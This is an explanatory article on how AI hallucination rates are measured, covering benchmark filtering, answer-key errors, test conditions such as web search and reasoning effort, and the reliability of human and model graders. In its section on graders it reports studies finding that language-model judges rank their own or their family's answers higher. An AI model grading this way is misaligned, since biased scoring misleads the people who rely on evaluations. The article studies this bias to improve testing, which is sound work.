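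When the tested model had the same base model as the model that did the filtering, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The order of the other models also changed depending on which model did the filtering. Phang and colleagues point out that some of that is probably chance, because when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few answers can move a model several places. Their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and chose from fixed options, so the effect may be larger or smaller for a current chatbot that answers freely.

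Evidence is milder from a larger benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which is a harder version of the multiple-choice exam benchmark MMLU. Its makers removed easy questions using a panel of models, in which Meta's older Llama 2 models held half the votes. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* found that keeping only the original questions that survived changed the order of models more than keeping a random selection or one of similar difficulty. The changes were mainly among models that scored little better than guessing and in the Llama 2 line. The paper did not establish any reversal among the filter models and the systems not derived from them. A filter can therefore distort comparisons with particular models and their relatives while leaving much of the ranking intact.

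Removing only the questions that every panel member solves distorts comparisons less. CritPt v2, a physics test in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, has 70 problems, and its "hard subset" leaves out the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. Each of the seven loses the same 30 successes, so their order on those attempts can't change, but an outside model can still gain on them. For example, if one of the seven solved 50 of the 70 problems and an outside model solved 45, including 25 of the 30 removed, then both solved 20 of the remaining 40, and a seven-percentage-point lead becomes a tie.

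### How SimpleQA Verified cut 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas and colleagues, all from Google, took SimpleQA apart to remove its repetitions and errors. They also measured how one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored after each step:

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
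| Respect websites' limits on AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Reconcile conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove questions that leading models all got right | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The first two steps removed repetition. Only one question per source page could stay, and two further passes removed questions with similar meanings or similar wording. In the table of examples that Haas and colleagues give, these passes left only one question about a Colombian municipality. The next step removed 809 questions, regardless of quality, because their source websites had restricted how AI companies may use their content.

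Balancing the topics makes the benchmark more varied, but not necessarily more representative. SimpleQA had too many questions asking for dates to be a general test of knowledge, but nobody has shown that users ask for dates, numbers, places and people in the proportions that Haas and colleagues chose. Those proportions determine how much each topic counts towards the score, and someone with a usage log could choose better ones.

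Reconciling the sources made the test easier, as one would expect. Haas and colleagues removed non-numerical questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources pointed to different answers, and corrected others. They removed numerical questions if any source differed from the reference answer by more than 5%, then added an acceptable range to many of the remaining answers. For instance, the accepted answer for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 changed from exactly 8,282 to anything between 8,199 and 8,365. Adding these ranges alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.9 points.

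The final step made the test harder again by removing 73 questions. Earlier, when choosing which of several similar questions to keep, Haas and colleagues had also preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. Averaged over 13 models, scores on the new benchmark are almost the same as on the old one, because the effects of the cleaning and the filtering roughly cancelled out.

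Some individual models did score lower. GPT-4o, one of the three filter models, lost 3.5 points. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which succeeded the filter model from Anthropic, lost 4.0 and 4.4. All three drops were statistically significant, and a filter based on those models' failures would produce drops like these. Haas and colleagues don't attribute them to the filter, and the new mix of topics may also have contributed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a successor to the third filter model, lost only 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro also led on the original SimpleQA, so the filter didn't create its lead.

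### Samples of real conversations

A sample of real conversations isn't selected for difficulty, because people ask whatever they want to know, but it still involves many choices. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* reports a 31.4% hallucination rate on its benchmark, AuthenHallu. The benchmark's 800 query-response pairs came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of one million chatbot conversations from April to August 2023.

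The researchers kept only English conversations with exactly two queries and two responses. They discarded unsafe content, conversations with redacted names, duplicates, and queries shorter than 3 words or longer than 156. They grouped the remaining conversations, about 48,000, by topic and dropped the groups that mostly involved stories or computer code, because such responses are hard to judge objectively. This left 25,600 conversations, less than 3% of the original million.

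The researchers drew 400 conversations from the 25,600, with each topic represented in proportion to its size. A topic with 2,062 conversations, for example, supplied 32. This resembles a stratified sample, but within each topic the researchers took the conversations closest to the centre of the group instead of drawing at random, which favoured typical queries over unusual ones. If models hallucinate more on unusual queries, the 31.4% hallucination rate is too low even for those 25,600 conversations.

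A company whose users ask a lot of mathematics questions could put its own topic shares into the weighting formula, but the rates for single topics are imprecise. The 800 pairs cover 24 topics, about 33 pairs each, so a rate of 60%, like the one for mathematics, has a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

AuthenHallu also defines hallucination more broadly than SimpleQA. For example, it counts a response that described amphetamine when the user had asked how to make it, which conflicts with the request but not necessarily with the facts. Conflicts with facts alone occurred in 19.6% of the pairs. Even trained annotators found such judgments difficult. The three who labelled the first 200 conversations had an agreement of 0.59, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A single annotator labelled the other 200.

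The conversations involve 25 models from 2023, so the 31.4% figure is weak evidence about a chatbot in late 2026. AuthenHallu is more useful as a demonstration of the method. Anyone who repeats it with current models should draw conversations at random within each topic and report how many each filter removed.

### Errors in the answer key

A well-chosen question can still have a wrong reference answer. OpenAI tried to prevent this by having a second person answer every SimpleQA question without seeing the first person's answer, and kept only questions on which the two agreed. A third person then answered a random sample of 1,000 and disagreed with the reference answer on 5.6% of them. OpenAI inspected these 56 cases and found that in half, the third person had made a mistake or the grader had wrongly rejected a good answer. The other half, 2.8% of the sample, had real faults, so OpenAI estimated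 an error rate of about 3%.

With 28 faulty questions in a sample of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the share of faulty questions is 1.8% to 3.8%, or roughly 80 to 165 of the 4,326 questions. The true number could be higher, because OpenAI looked only at disagreements and would have missed an error if all three people relied on the same mistaken website.

Haas and colleagues removed far more, dropping 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) when they reconciled the sources. This is partly because their standard was stricter, as they removed any question whose sources conflicted. Another likely reason is that their earlier steps had favoured questions that three models got wrong, and filtering for difficulty tends to collect faulty questions.

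Keeping only the questions that a model appears to get wrong can greatly increase the share with wrong reference answers. Suppose 300 of 10,000 candidate questions have wrong reference answers, and a model answers 90% of the other 9,700 correctly. It gets 970 sound questions wrong. The grader also marks nearly all of its answers to the 300 faulty questions as wrong, including the ones that are right. If the tester keeps only the apparent failures, about 300 of the roughly 1,270 remaining questions are faulty, or 24% instead of 3%. If the model answers 98% of the sound questions correctly, the faulty share rises to about 61%. Questions filtered with a better model therefore need more careful checking.

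Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in MNLI and SNLI, the two of their four datasets for which they had five people's labels per item. When the filter model was stronger, people had agreed less on the items that remained. Some of these items may be hard or ambiguous rather than mislabelled, but a benchmark that accepts only one answer scores them all the same way. Filtering with a more varied panel of models wouldn't solve this, because the pattern appeared with every filter model they tried.

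Faulty questions limit measured accuracy. If 3% of reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly has a measured accuracy of 97% and a measured hallucination rate of 3%. If it recognises an ambiguous question and abstains, it is not wrongly counted as hallucinating, but it still loses the point for accuracy. A model can score above 97% only by repeating errors in the answer key, perhaps because it learned from the same websites.

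How much this matters depends on how often the model is really wrong. The next table assumes that 3% of the questions are faulty and that the grader marks every answer to them as wrong:

| Error rate on sound questions | Measured error rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 41.8% |
| 10% | 12.7% |
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 0.5% | 3.5% |

The faulty questions hardly change the result when the true error rate is 40%, but at 1% they account for three-quarters of the recorded errors. A developer who halves the true error rate from 1% to 0.5% would see the measured rate fall by only about an eighth.

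Models with web access are already in this range on short factual questions. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models may use tools, so errors in the answer key could account for a large part of the remaining wrong answers. A tester can look for these errors by rechecking every question to which several strong models give the same "wrong" answer. However, this finds only the faults that lower scores, so correcting them can only raise accuracy. It misses questions where a model repeats the key's mistake. Checking a random sample of questions, including ones marked correct, can find both kinds of fault.

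## How much does the rate depend on how the test is run?

Two testers can put the same questions to the same model, use the same flawless answer key, and still report different hallucination rates, for example because only one let the model search the web. On FActScore's biographies, OpenAI reports claim-level hallucination rates of 1.0% with browsing enabled and 3.7% with browsing disabled for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Each rate applies only under the conditions of its test, which also include the instructions, the reasoning effort, the length of the conversation and the date.

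### Opposite instructions about guessing

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, adds a short instruction after every question when it runs Haas and colleagues' SimpleQA Verified. It tells models that the task is "a guessing game, not a test" and that there is no penalty for being wrong, and it asks for a single best guess. On AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues instead tell models to admit ignorance rather than risk a wrong answer.

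Epoch AI added its instruction in August 2026. Before then, it gave models only the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions, so its accuracy could not exceed 18%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. With the instruction, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1% across the models that Epoch AI retested, and Epoch AI retired the older scores.

Epoch AI's version measures how many facts a model can produce when pushed. Artificial Analysis' version also measures whether the model can tell which of its answers to trust. Take a model that knows 40 answers in 100 and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others:

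| Per 100 questions | Told to guess | Told to decline if it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 40 |
| Wrong | 48 | 0 |
| Declined | 0 | 60 |

The model's knowledge is the same in both columns, but its wrong answers fall from 48% of all questions to zero. Its hallucination rate falls from 100% to zero by Artificial Analysis' definition, which leaves correct answers out of the total. Any model that always attempts a full answer and makes at least one mistake has a rate of 100% by that definition, so the rate would be useless with Epoch AI's instruction. Epoch AI reports only accuracy.

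The two tests give different instructions, so their results can't be compared directly. Their questions also differ, so no simple adjustment would convert one result into the other. To measure an instruction's effect, a tester has to keep the questions the same and change only the instruction's wording.

Earn Honest Dollar, which runs a marketplace for AI agents, asked 16 models to extract details that were missing from web pages (*Calling the AI bluff*, 2026). When told to return an empty value and not to guess, the models made something up in 20.2% of cases, compared with 70.7% without that instruction. The rates for individual models are rough because each had only one run on about 36 pages, but all 16 improved with the instruction. Some of the improvement may come from telling the models how to report a missing value rather than from telling them not to guess.

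Artificial Analysis' instruction also doesn't mention the 50% threshold built into the net score. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure will decline questions it should have attempted and get a lower net score, even though many people would consider its reading of the prompt reasonable.

### Web search and checked citations

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) varied several conditions on one benchmark. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the model's first two responses, another language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question based on the conversation so far, so each conversation has three turns.

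The instructions require the model to cite a source for its factual claims. The grader then looks up the source, in full text where possible, and counts the claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support the claim. One response cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but it says the answers should not change over time, so the claim counted as a hallucination. For programming, the grader instead looks for invented packages and functions, and counts the whole response as a hallucination if it finds any.

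To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the opening questions in each of the first three fields and checked up to five claims per response. They ran two leading models from late 2025 with and without web search:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
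| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, giving it a lower average than GPT-5.2-thinking, which has the lower average without search. The ranking changes in the opposite direction in programming, where Opus 4.5 has the lower rate only without search. Search apparently raised Opus 4.5's rate in programming and GPT-5.2-thinking's rate on legal cases, but both increases are small enough to be chance. The averages also need careful interpretation because they combine claim-level rates in three fields with a response-level rate in the fourth.

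An 84% rate can include true statements, because a true statement with a wrong citation fails. Without search, the model has to cite from memory, and in the legal questions a wrong year is enough to fail.

On research questions, web search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDF files from the search results, and many papers are published as PDFs. A later model with a better search tool might do much better on the same questions, so a report should describe the search tool, not just say that the model had web access.

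### Reasoning effort and longer conversations

Many models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4% with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Turning reasoning on lowered the rate a lot, but raising the effort further didn't lower it consistently. The setting hardly mattered for Opus 4.5, which had rates of 46.2% at low effort, 44.7% at medium and 44.8% at high.

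Fan and colleagues suggest that models that reason more also write longer, more detailed answers, which gives them more chances to make errors. The grader checked 1,184 claims by Opus 4.5 at low effort and 1,454 at high effort. The hallucination rate fell slightly, but the number of hallucinated claims rose from about 547 to 651.

Claude Fable 5.2's results on AA-Omniscience, which asks for short answers, also differ little between the highest effort settings. Its accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 were for "max" effort, and Artificial Analysis reports 78% and 65 at "xhigh" and 77% and 64 at "high". These scores work out to 12 or 13 wrong answers per 100 questions at each setting. Lower settings could differ more, so Artificial Analysis is right to label each result with its setting.

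The hallucination rate also depends on the length of the conversation. In HalluHard's legal, research and medical conversations, it rose from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes. In the research conversations, between 4% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn came up again later, depending on the model.

This is plausible, but the questions also change from turn to turn. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, and Fan and colleagues attribute this to the questions narrowing from building a program to fixing one function. The legal follow-ups may have been harder than the opening questions. Asking the model the same follow-ups in a fresh conversation, with a correct summary of the earlier turns, would help separate the two explanations.

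Follow-up questions also make models harder to compare, because they depend on what the model has just written. Two models get the same first question but usually not the same second or third. Publishing the rate for each turn lets readers compare models on the first turn alone, where the questions are identical.

### Wrong on one day, right on the next

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in 2026, covers ten weeks in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading AI models the same questions every day. Full Fact scores the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Consistency means giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded. For this first report, staff annotated by hand the repeated responses to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and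 asylum support.

Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive topics. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact also found a few clear inconsistencies, including a model that stopped giving a coherent answer. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a general error rate, but a test run on a single day would have missed any answer that changed from right to wrong the next day.

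A model's answer can change by chance or because the conditions changed, for example because the developer updated the model or the search returned a different web page. A tester who asks once a day can't tell which happened. A model that always has a 50% chance of getting a certain question wrong will be wrong on Sunday and right on Monday in a quarter of all weeks. If the tester asks five times each day, the same model will give five wrong answers on Sunday and five right ones on Monday in only about one week in a thousand, so a change in the conditions would be a much better explanation for that result.

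Testers can't remove all the chance variation by fixing the settings. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks its words, but answers vary even at zero, for example because of how the provider batches requests. The source is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside testers published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

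Over a large test, much of this variation averages out. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and report that the standard deviation of the net score was below 0.005. That figure is presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, which would make it less than half a point on the published scale from −100 to 100, because changing a single answer among 6,000 would move the published score by more than 0.005. They concluded that one run was enough. That may well be true for the overall score, but one run can't identify the questions a model gets right only half the time.

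For variation between runs, a report should state how many times the tester asked each question, how the answers were combined and how much the results varied. For variation between conditions, it should state what the conditions were:

- the exact model version, the company that ran it, and the dates of the test
- the full instructions, including anything about guessing or declining
- the reasoning effort, temperature and any limit on length
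- the tools, such as web search, and what the model could open with them
- the number of turns, and who or what wrote the follow-up questions

The company serving the model matters because, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns, providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Without a list of the test conditions, a reader can't tell whether a revised figure, like those OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra, reflects a new model, new settings or a corrected mistake. More runs can't replace that list, since even a hundred runs with web search don't measure how the model does without it.

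### The same conditions for every model, or the best for each?

If every model gets the same prompt and settings, a tester can't favour one of them by giving it a better prompt. Artificial Analysis follows this approach and promises "identical conditions", but the rules it applies to every model allow some settings to differ. It sets the temperature to 0 for models without reasoning and 0.6 for those with it, unless the developer recommends something else, and it lets reasoning models write as much as their developers allow.

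The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants all models to be graded the same way whatever the purpose of the test, but says the choice of prompts and settings should depend on that purpose. A tester who wants to know what a model can do has to find prompts and settings that suit it, because a poor result with an unsuitable prompt is weak evidence of what the model could do with a better one.

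Testing models under identical conditions isn't always fair. Epoch AI gave every model only the question, and Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions. That result was a nearly worthless measure of the model's knowledge, though it accurately measured what a user would get by typing in the question.

A tester who looks for each model's best conditions may try many prompts and report the luckiest. The network therefore advises tuning the prompt on one set of questions and reporting results on another, and suggests keeping 20–30% of the items for the final test as a starting point. Testing on fewer questions widens the margin of error, which at 50% accuracy doubles from about 3 points with 1,000 questions to 6 with 250. Epoch AI instead compared nine instructions and the bare question on the same 1,000 questions it uses for its published scores. This is less of a problem than choosing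 a different instruction for each model would be, because every model gets the winning one.

A prompt that tells the model to decline every question would give the lowest hallucination rate, so the rate alone can't determine which prompt is best. Someone choosing a model for a product usually needs a test with the instructions, tools and reasoning effort that the product will use, rather than a standard prompt or the best possible one.

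## How should a grader be chosen and checked?

When Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026, it changed the questions and replaced the grader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. If the two models apply the rules differently, the same answer can count as correct on one version and incorrect on the other. A tester has to choose the grader as carefully as the questions, and then measure how often the grader is wrong.

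### People, answer keys and claim checkers

Human grading starts with a rubric, a written set of rules that defines each label and settles borderline cases. Ideally, at least two people label each response independently, without knowing which model wrote it. They then discuss their disagreements or pass them to a third person. Human grading is slow and expensive, so for many benchmarks people check only a sample of an automatic grader's labels.

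For short answers, the grader is usually a language model with an answer key and a prompt containing rules and worked examples, as in SimpleQA. With the prompt that Jackson and colleagues published for AA-Omniscience, the grader replies with a single letter from A to D. Software version numbers must match exactly under that prompt's rules, so "1.5" is incorrect if the reference answer is "1.5.0".

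The rules can also conflict. One example in the same prompt marks "100.2 million" correct against a reference answer of 100 million, because it is right to the last significant figure. Another marks "28.1 million" only partially correct against a reference answer of 28 million, because it gives more detail than required. A third accepts 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73. Even a very capable model can't grade numbers consistently by following all three.

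Long answers need a pipeline that checks them claim by claim, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-5. FActScore introduced this method, and a 2024 system called SAFE extended it to other kinds of long answer, using web searches for the checks. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, built a recent successor for medical questions:

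1. GPT-5.4 answers a question about heart disease in six or seven sentences, without access to the guidelines.
2. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, splits the answer into claims that each state one fact. It marks claims about the particular patient, because a general guideline can't confirm or refute them.
3. A search retrieves the five passages from the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines that are most similar to each claim.
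4. GPT-4.1-mini reads the passages and labels the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable.

A further step rewrites the refuted claims, but measuring a hallucination rate doesn't require it. Each of the other steps can distort the rate. If the second step drops the words "in patients over 75", it can turn a true sentence into a false claim. If the third step misses the relevant passage, a false claim can go undetected.

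### Why 95% agreement can mean nothing

The simplest check on a grader is raw agreement, the share of answers it labels the same way people do. This can be misleading when hallucinations are rare. Suppose people find 50 hallucinations in 1,000 answers. A grader that flags nothing agrees with them on the other 950, so its raw agreement is 95%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

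kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each grader assigned labels at random, in its usual proportions. In the example, people label 95% of answers sound and the grader labels 100% sound, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 95%. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0, while perfect agreement would give 1.

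Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's alpha calculates the expected disagreement from all the graders' pooled labels. It works with more than two graders and with missing labels, and it can weight disagreements by severity, so that confusing "correct" with "partially correct" counts less than confusing "correct" with "incorrect". For the grader that flags nothing, the observed disagreement is 5.0% and the expected disagreement is about 4.9%, which gives an alpha of −0.03, slightly worse than chance.

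This happens with real graders too. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small language models label whether a chatbot's medical answers recommended lab tests or a specialist. Two graders agreed on 97.6% of the answers but had a kappa of 0.000, while another pair agreed on 96.2% and had a kappa of 0.375. Nearly all the labels were "no", and the first pair did not agree on which answers to label "yes".

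Kappa also depends on how common hallucinations are. Take a grader that catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers. Its kappa is 0.85 if half of all answers are hallucinations, 0.61 if 5% are, and 0.25 if 1% are. Liu and colleagues mention 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement between people. By that standard, this grader would pass on a benchmark of hard questions, where hallucinations are common, and fail on one of everyday questions, where they are rare, even though both its error rates stay the same.

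### The table behind the statistic

Neither agreement nor kappa shows which way a grader's mistakes push the hallucination rate. The next table compares three graders on the same 1,000 answers, of which 50 are hallucinations:

| | Flags nothing | Misses half | Flags too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations flagged | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Hallucinations missed | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Sound answers wrongly flagged | 0 | 25 | 50 |
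| Sound answers accepted | 950 | 925 | 900 |
| Agreement with people | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Measured hallucination rate | 0% | 5% | 10% |

The grader with the highest kappa gives a rate twice the true one. The middle grader's rate is exactly right only because its 25 false alarms happen to offset the 25 hallucinations it misses. If a better model hallucinated in 10 of 1,000 answers, the same grader would catch about 5 of them and flag about 26 sound answers, giving a measured rate of 3.1% instead of the true 1%.

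A report should therefore publish the full table of grader labels against human labels. The table gives the detection rate (the share of real hallucinations that the grader flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags), which a tester needs to correct the measured rate. For a grader with four labels, such as AA-Omniscience's, the table has four rows and four columns. Each model should have its own table if there are enough human labels, because a grader may be more accurate on one model's style than another's.

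The labelled sample has to include responses the grader accepted, because those contain any errors it missed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking model graders against human judgements on a representative sample and keeping logs for both the grader and the tested model.

### What AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified report

Jackson and colleagues compared four graders for AA-Omniscience with manual human grading and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it matched the human labels better than GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen model did. They give no agreement figure, so readers can't tell how closely it matched. Artificial Analysis' description of version 1.1 lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the new grader, also without an agreement figure.

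Even a small grader error rate would matter for the best models. Claude Fable 5.2 was marked right on about 79% of the questions and wrong on 12%. If the grader had wrongly rejected 2% of the model's correct answers, those mistakes would account for about 1.6 of the 12 percentage points.

Haas and colleagues took a different approach for SimpleQA Verified and searched for responses that confused the original SimpleQA grader. They had it grade each response ten times, at a high temperature so that its labels would vary, and read the responses with the most disagreement. The difficult ones included correct answers with extra information, numbers that were nearly right, and vague replies that might or might not count as an attempt. Haas and colleagues then changed the grading prompt in three main ways:

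- **Numbers:** The grader now uses the accepted ranges in the answer key instead of deciding for itself how precise a number must be. A range is usually about 1% either way, or 5% for very large quantities. Small counts must still match exactly.
- **Extra information:** Only the part of the response that directly answers the question counts, provided the rest does not contradict the reference answer.
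- **Hedging:** A response may mention several candidates if it settles on one, which the grader then judges. "Either Weghorst or van Dijk, I'm not sure" counts as not attempted.

These rules are clearer, though not always stricter. For example, one question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the grader accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. Repeated grading can't reveal consistent mistakes, because a grader that makes the same mistake ten times out of ten appears perfectly reliable. Finding these mistakes requires comparing the grades with trusted labels.

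### An audit of 606 flagged claims

Masimov and colleagues made that comparison for their cardiology pipeline. They ran 160 questions three times with four different ways of searching the guidelines, and the checker flagged a claim as refuted 606 times. They then reviewed every flag by hand:

| What the flagged claim turned out to be | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A true hallucination that contradicts the guidelines | 284 | 47% |
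| A claim consistent with the guidelines, wrongly refuted | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source, with no direct contradiction in the guidelines | 50 | 8% |
| Based on a different version of the guidelines | 37 | 6% |

Fewer than half of the checker's flags were true hallucinations, and the share was only 51% for the best search method. Masimov and colleagues conclude that an evaluation that trusted the checker would report about twice as many hallucinations as it had found.

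The checker also missed false claims, so the overall hallucination rate wouldn't necessarily be twice too high. A doctor of internal medicine reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's labels and found 5 errors. The sample deliberately included more claims that a second grader had disputed, so Masimov and colleagues weighted the result and estimated that 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong. This is about 450 claims, more than the 284 hallucinations the checker caught.

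The caught and missed errors together make up about 4.9% of all claims that the checker flagged or accepted. The 606 flags make up 4.1%, so a rate based on the flags alone would have been close to the estimated true rate, even though most flags were wrong. This is weak support for the checker, because the estimate of missed errors is so uncertain that the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 8.4%.

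The human labels may undercount hallucinations. The doctor reviewed only those flagged claims that the first review had provisionally labelled true hallucinations, so the doctor's review could lower their number but not raise it. The second grader, GPT-5.4, also refuted 113 of the 235 claims in the "wrongly refuted" row. If all 113 were real hallucinations, the share of correct flags would rise from 47% to 66%. But GPT-5.4 used the same prompt and passages as the first grader, so it may have made the same mistakes.

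The two graders agreed on 74.2% of 906 decisions, with a kappa of 0.505. Two-thirds of those decisions concerned flagged claims, which made up only about 4% of the claims in the experiment. Weighting flagged claims to match that share raises raw agreement to 95% and lowers kappa slightly, to about 0.48. A report that gives an agreement figure should therefore describe the sample it came from.

A single run flagged 36–41% of the 59 distinct hallucinations that the audit confirmed, while three runs together flagged 71–80%. Masimov and colleagues recommend running the pipeline three times to catch more errors. But each run began with a newly written answer, so some hallucinations may not have been present in every run. Grading the same answers three times would show how much of the variation comes from the checker.

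### Findings that depend on the grader

Grader errors can also create false differences between groups of questions. Liu and colleagues generated questions from invented patients who differed in gender, race and writing style, and collected 29,256 answers from three language models. Three small models graded the answers, including one that had written some of them. The graders agreed poorly, with an average kappa of 0.118 on three yes-or-no labels about the advice.

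Two graders, OLMo and Qwen, gave opposite results for the same set of answers. When OLMo was the grader, answers to questions that lacked detail recommended seeking medical care more often than answers to questions written with attention to detail. When Qwen was the grader, they recommended it less often. Both differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce differences so large. The number of hallucinations found also depended on which model wrote the answers and which one graded them.

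Without human labels, nobody can tell which grader was right, or whether either was. The graders had only 7 to 13 billion parameters and received no answer key, so current models with good sources would probably agree more. But more data would not correct a grader's bias. Liu and colleagues recommend using several graders and publishing how well they agree.

### Graders that favour their own family

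A grader that is equally strict with every model distorts the rates but may leave the ranking intact. A grader that favours models from its own developer is worse, because it can create a gap between models that hallucinate equally often. Suppose two models both hallucinate in 4% of their answers. The grader catches every hallucination, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the sound answers from one model and 3% of those from the other, which comes from the grader's developer. The measured rates are then 8.8% and 6.9%.

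This bias is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answers may be right that they are better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, separated bias from answer quality by comparing how different graders ranked the same answer. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did.

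All eight models favoured themselves, but by very different amounts, such as 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Removing the grading criteria left the average bias almost unchanged, at 1.26. Showing the graders which model had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, so hiding the names is not an effective remedy. When Ansari and colleagues compared whole families instead of single models, the bias was 1.27 places, but that figure includes models grading their own answers.

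How self-preference is measured also matters. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other graders did, but ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. It was evidently a strict scorer in general, so its scores alone would have hidden its preference for its own answers.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders favour other models from their own family, with no model grading its own text. Graders from four older open-weight families (models that anyone can download) chose between two answers at a time. When the researchers compared how a grader treated its own family with how it treated the others, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi hardly at all, mostly because Qwen's answers were better. When they compared how different graders treated the same family, Qwen and Yi each gave their own family 7.6 percentage points of extra support,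 and the average across all four families was 6.7 points.

Graders may score answers from their own model family higher because that text is more predictable to them. In Awuni and colleagues' data, such answers were about twice as predictable to the grader, measured per word fragment, and accounting for this reduced the measured family effect by 61%. This is a correlation, and some bias remained.

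Not every study finds that graders favor models from their own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared graders' scores with human scores on the same answers and found no significant own-family preference in any of three families. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, comparisons between models stayed much the same whichever grader was used, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro graded alone.

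Most of this evidence comes from grading overall quality, where a grader has a lot of discretion. Matching a name against an answer key leaves much less, so the bias in AA-Omniscience or SimpleQA is probably smaller. Some may remain, because *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that models that process images favoured their own outputs both with and without reference answers. A tester can check for this bias on a fixed set of human-labelled answers by comparing the grader's false-alarm and detection rates for its own model family with those for other families.

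### How good are the human labels?

All these checks assume that the human labels are right. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two labellers who were both language technology researchers agreed on only 66.5% of 400 pairs of answers, with a kappa of 0.482. Judging which of two answers is better is more subjective than checking a fact, but the AuthenHallu annotators, who were looking for hallucinations, reached a kappa of only 0.59.

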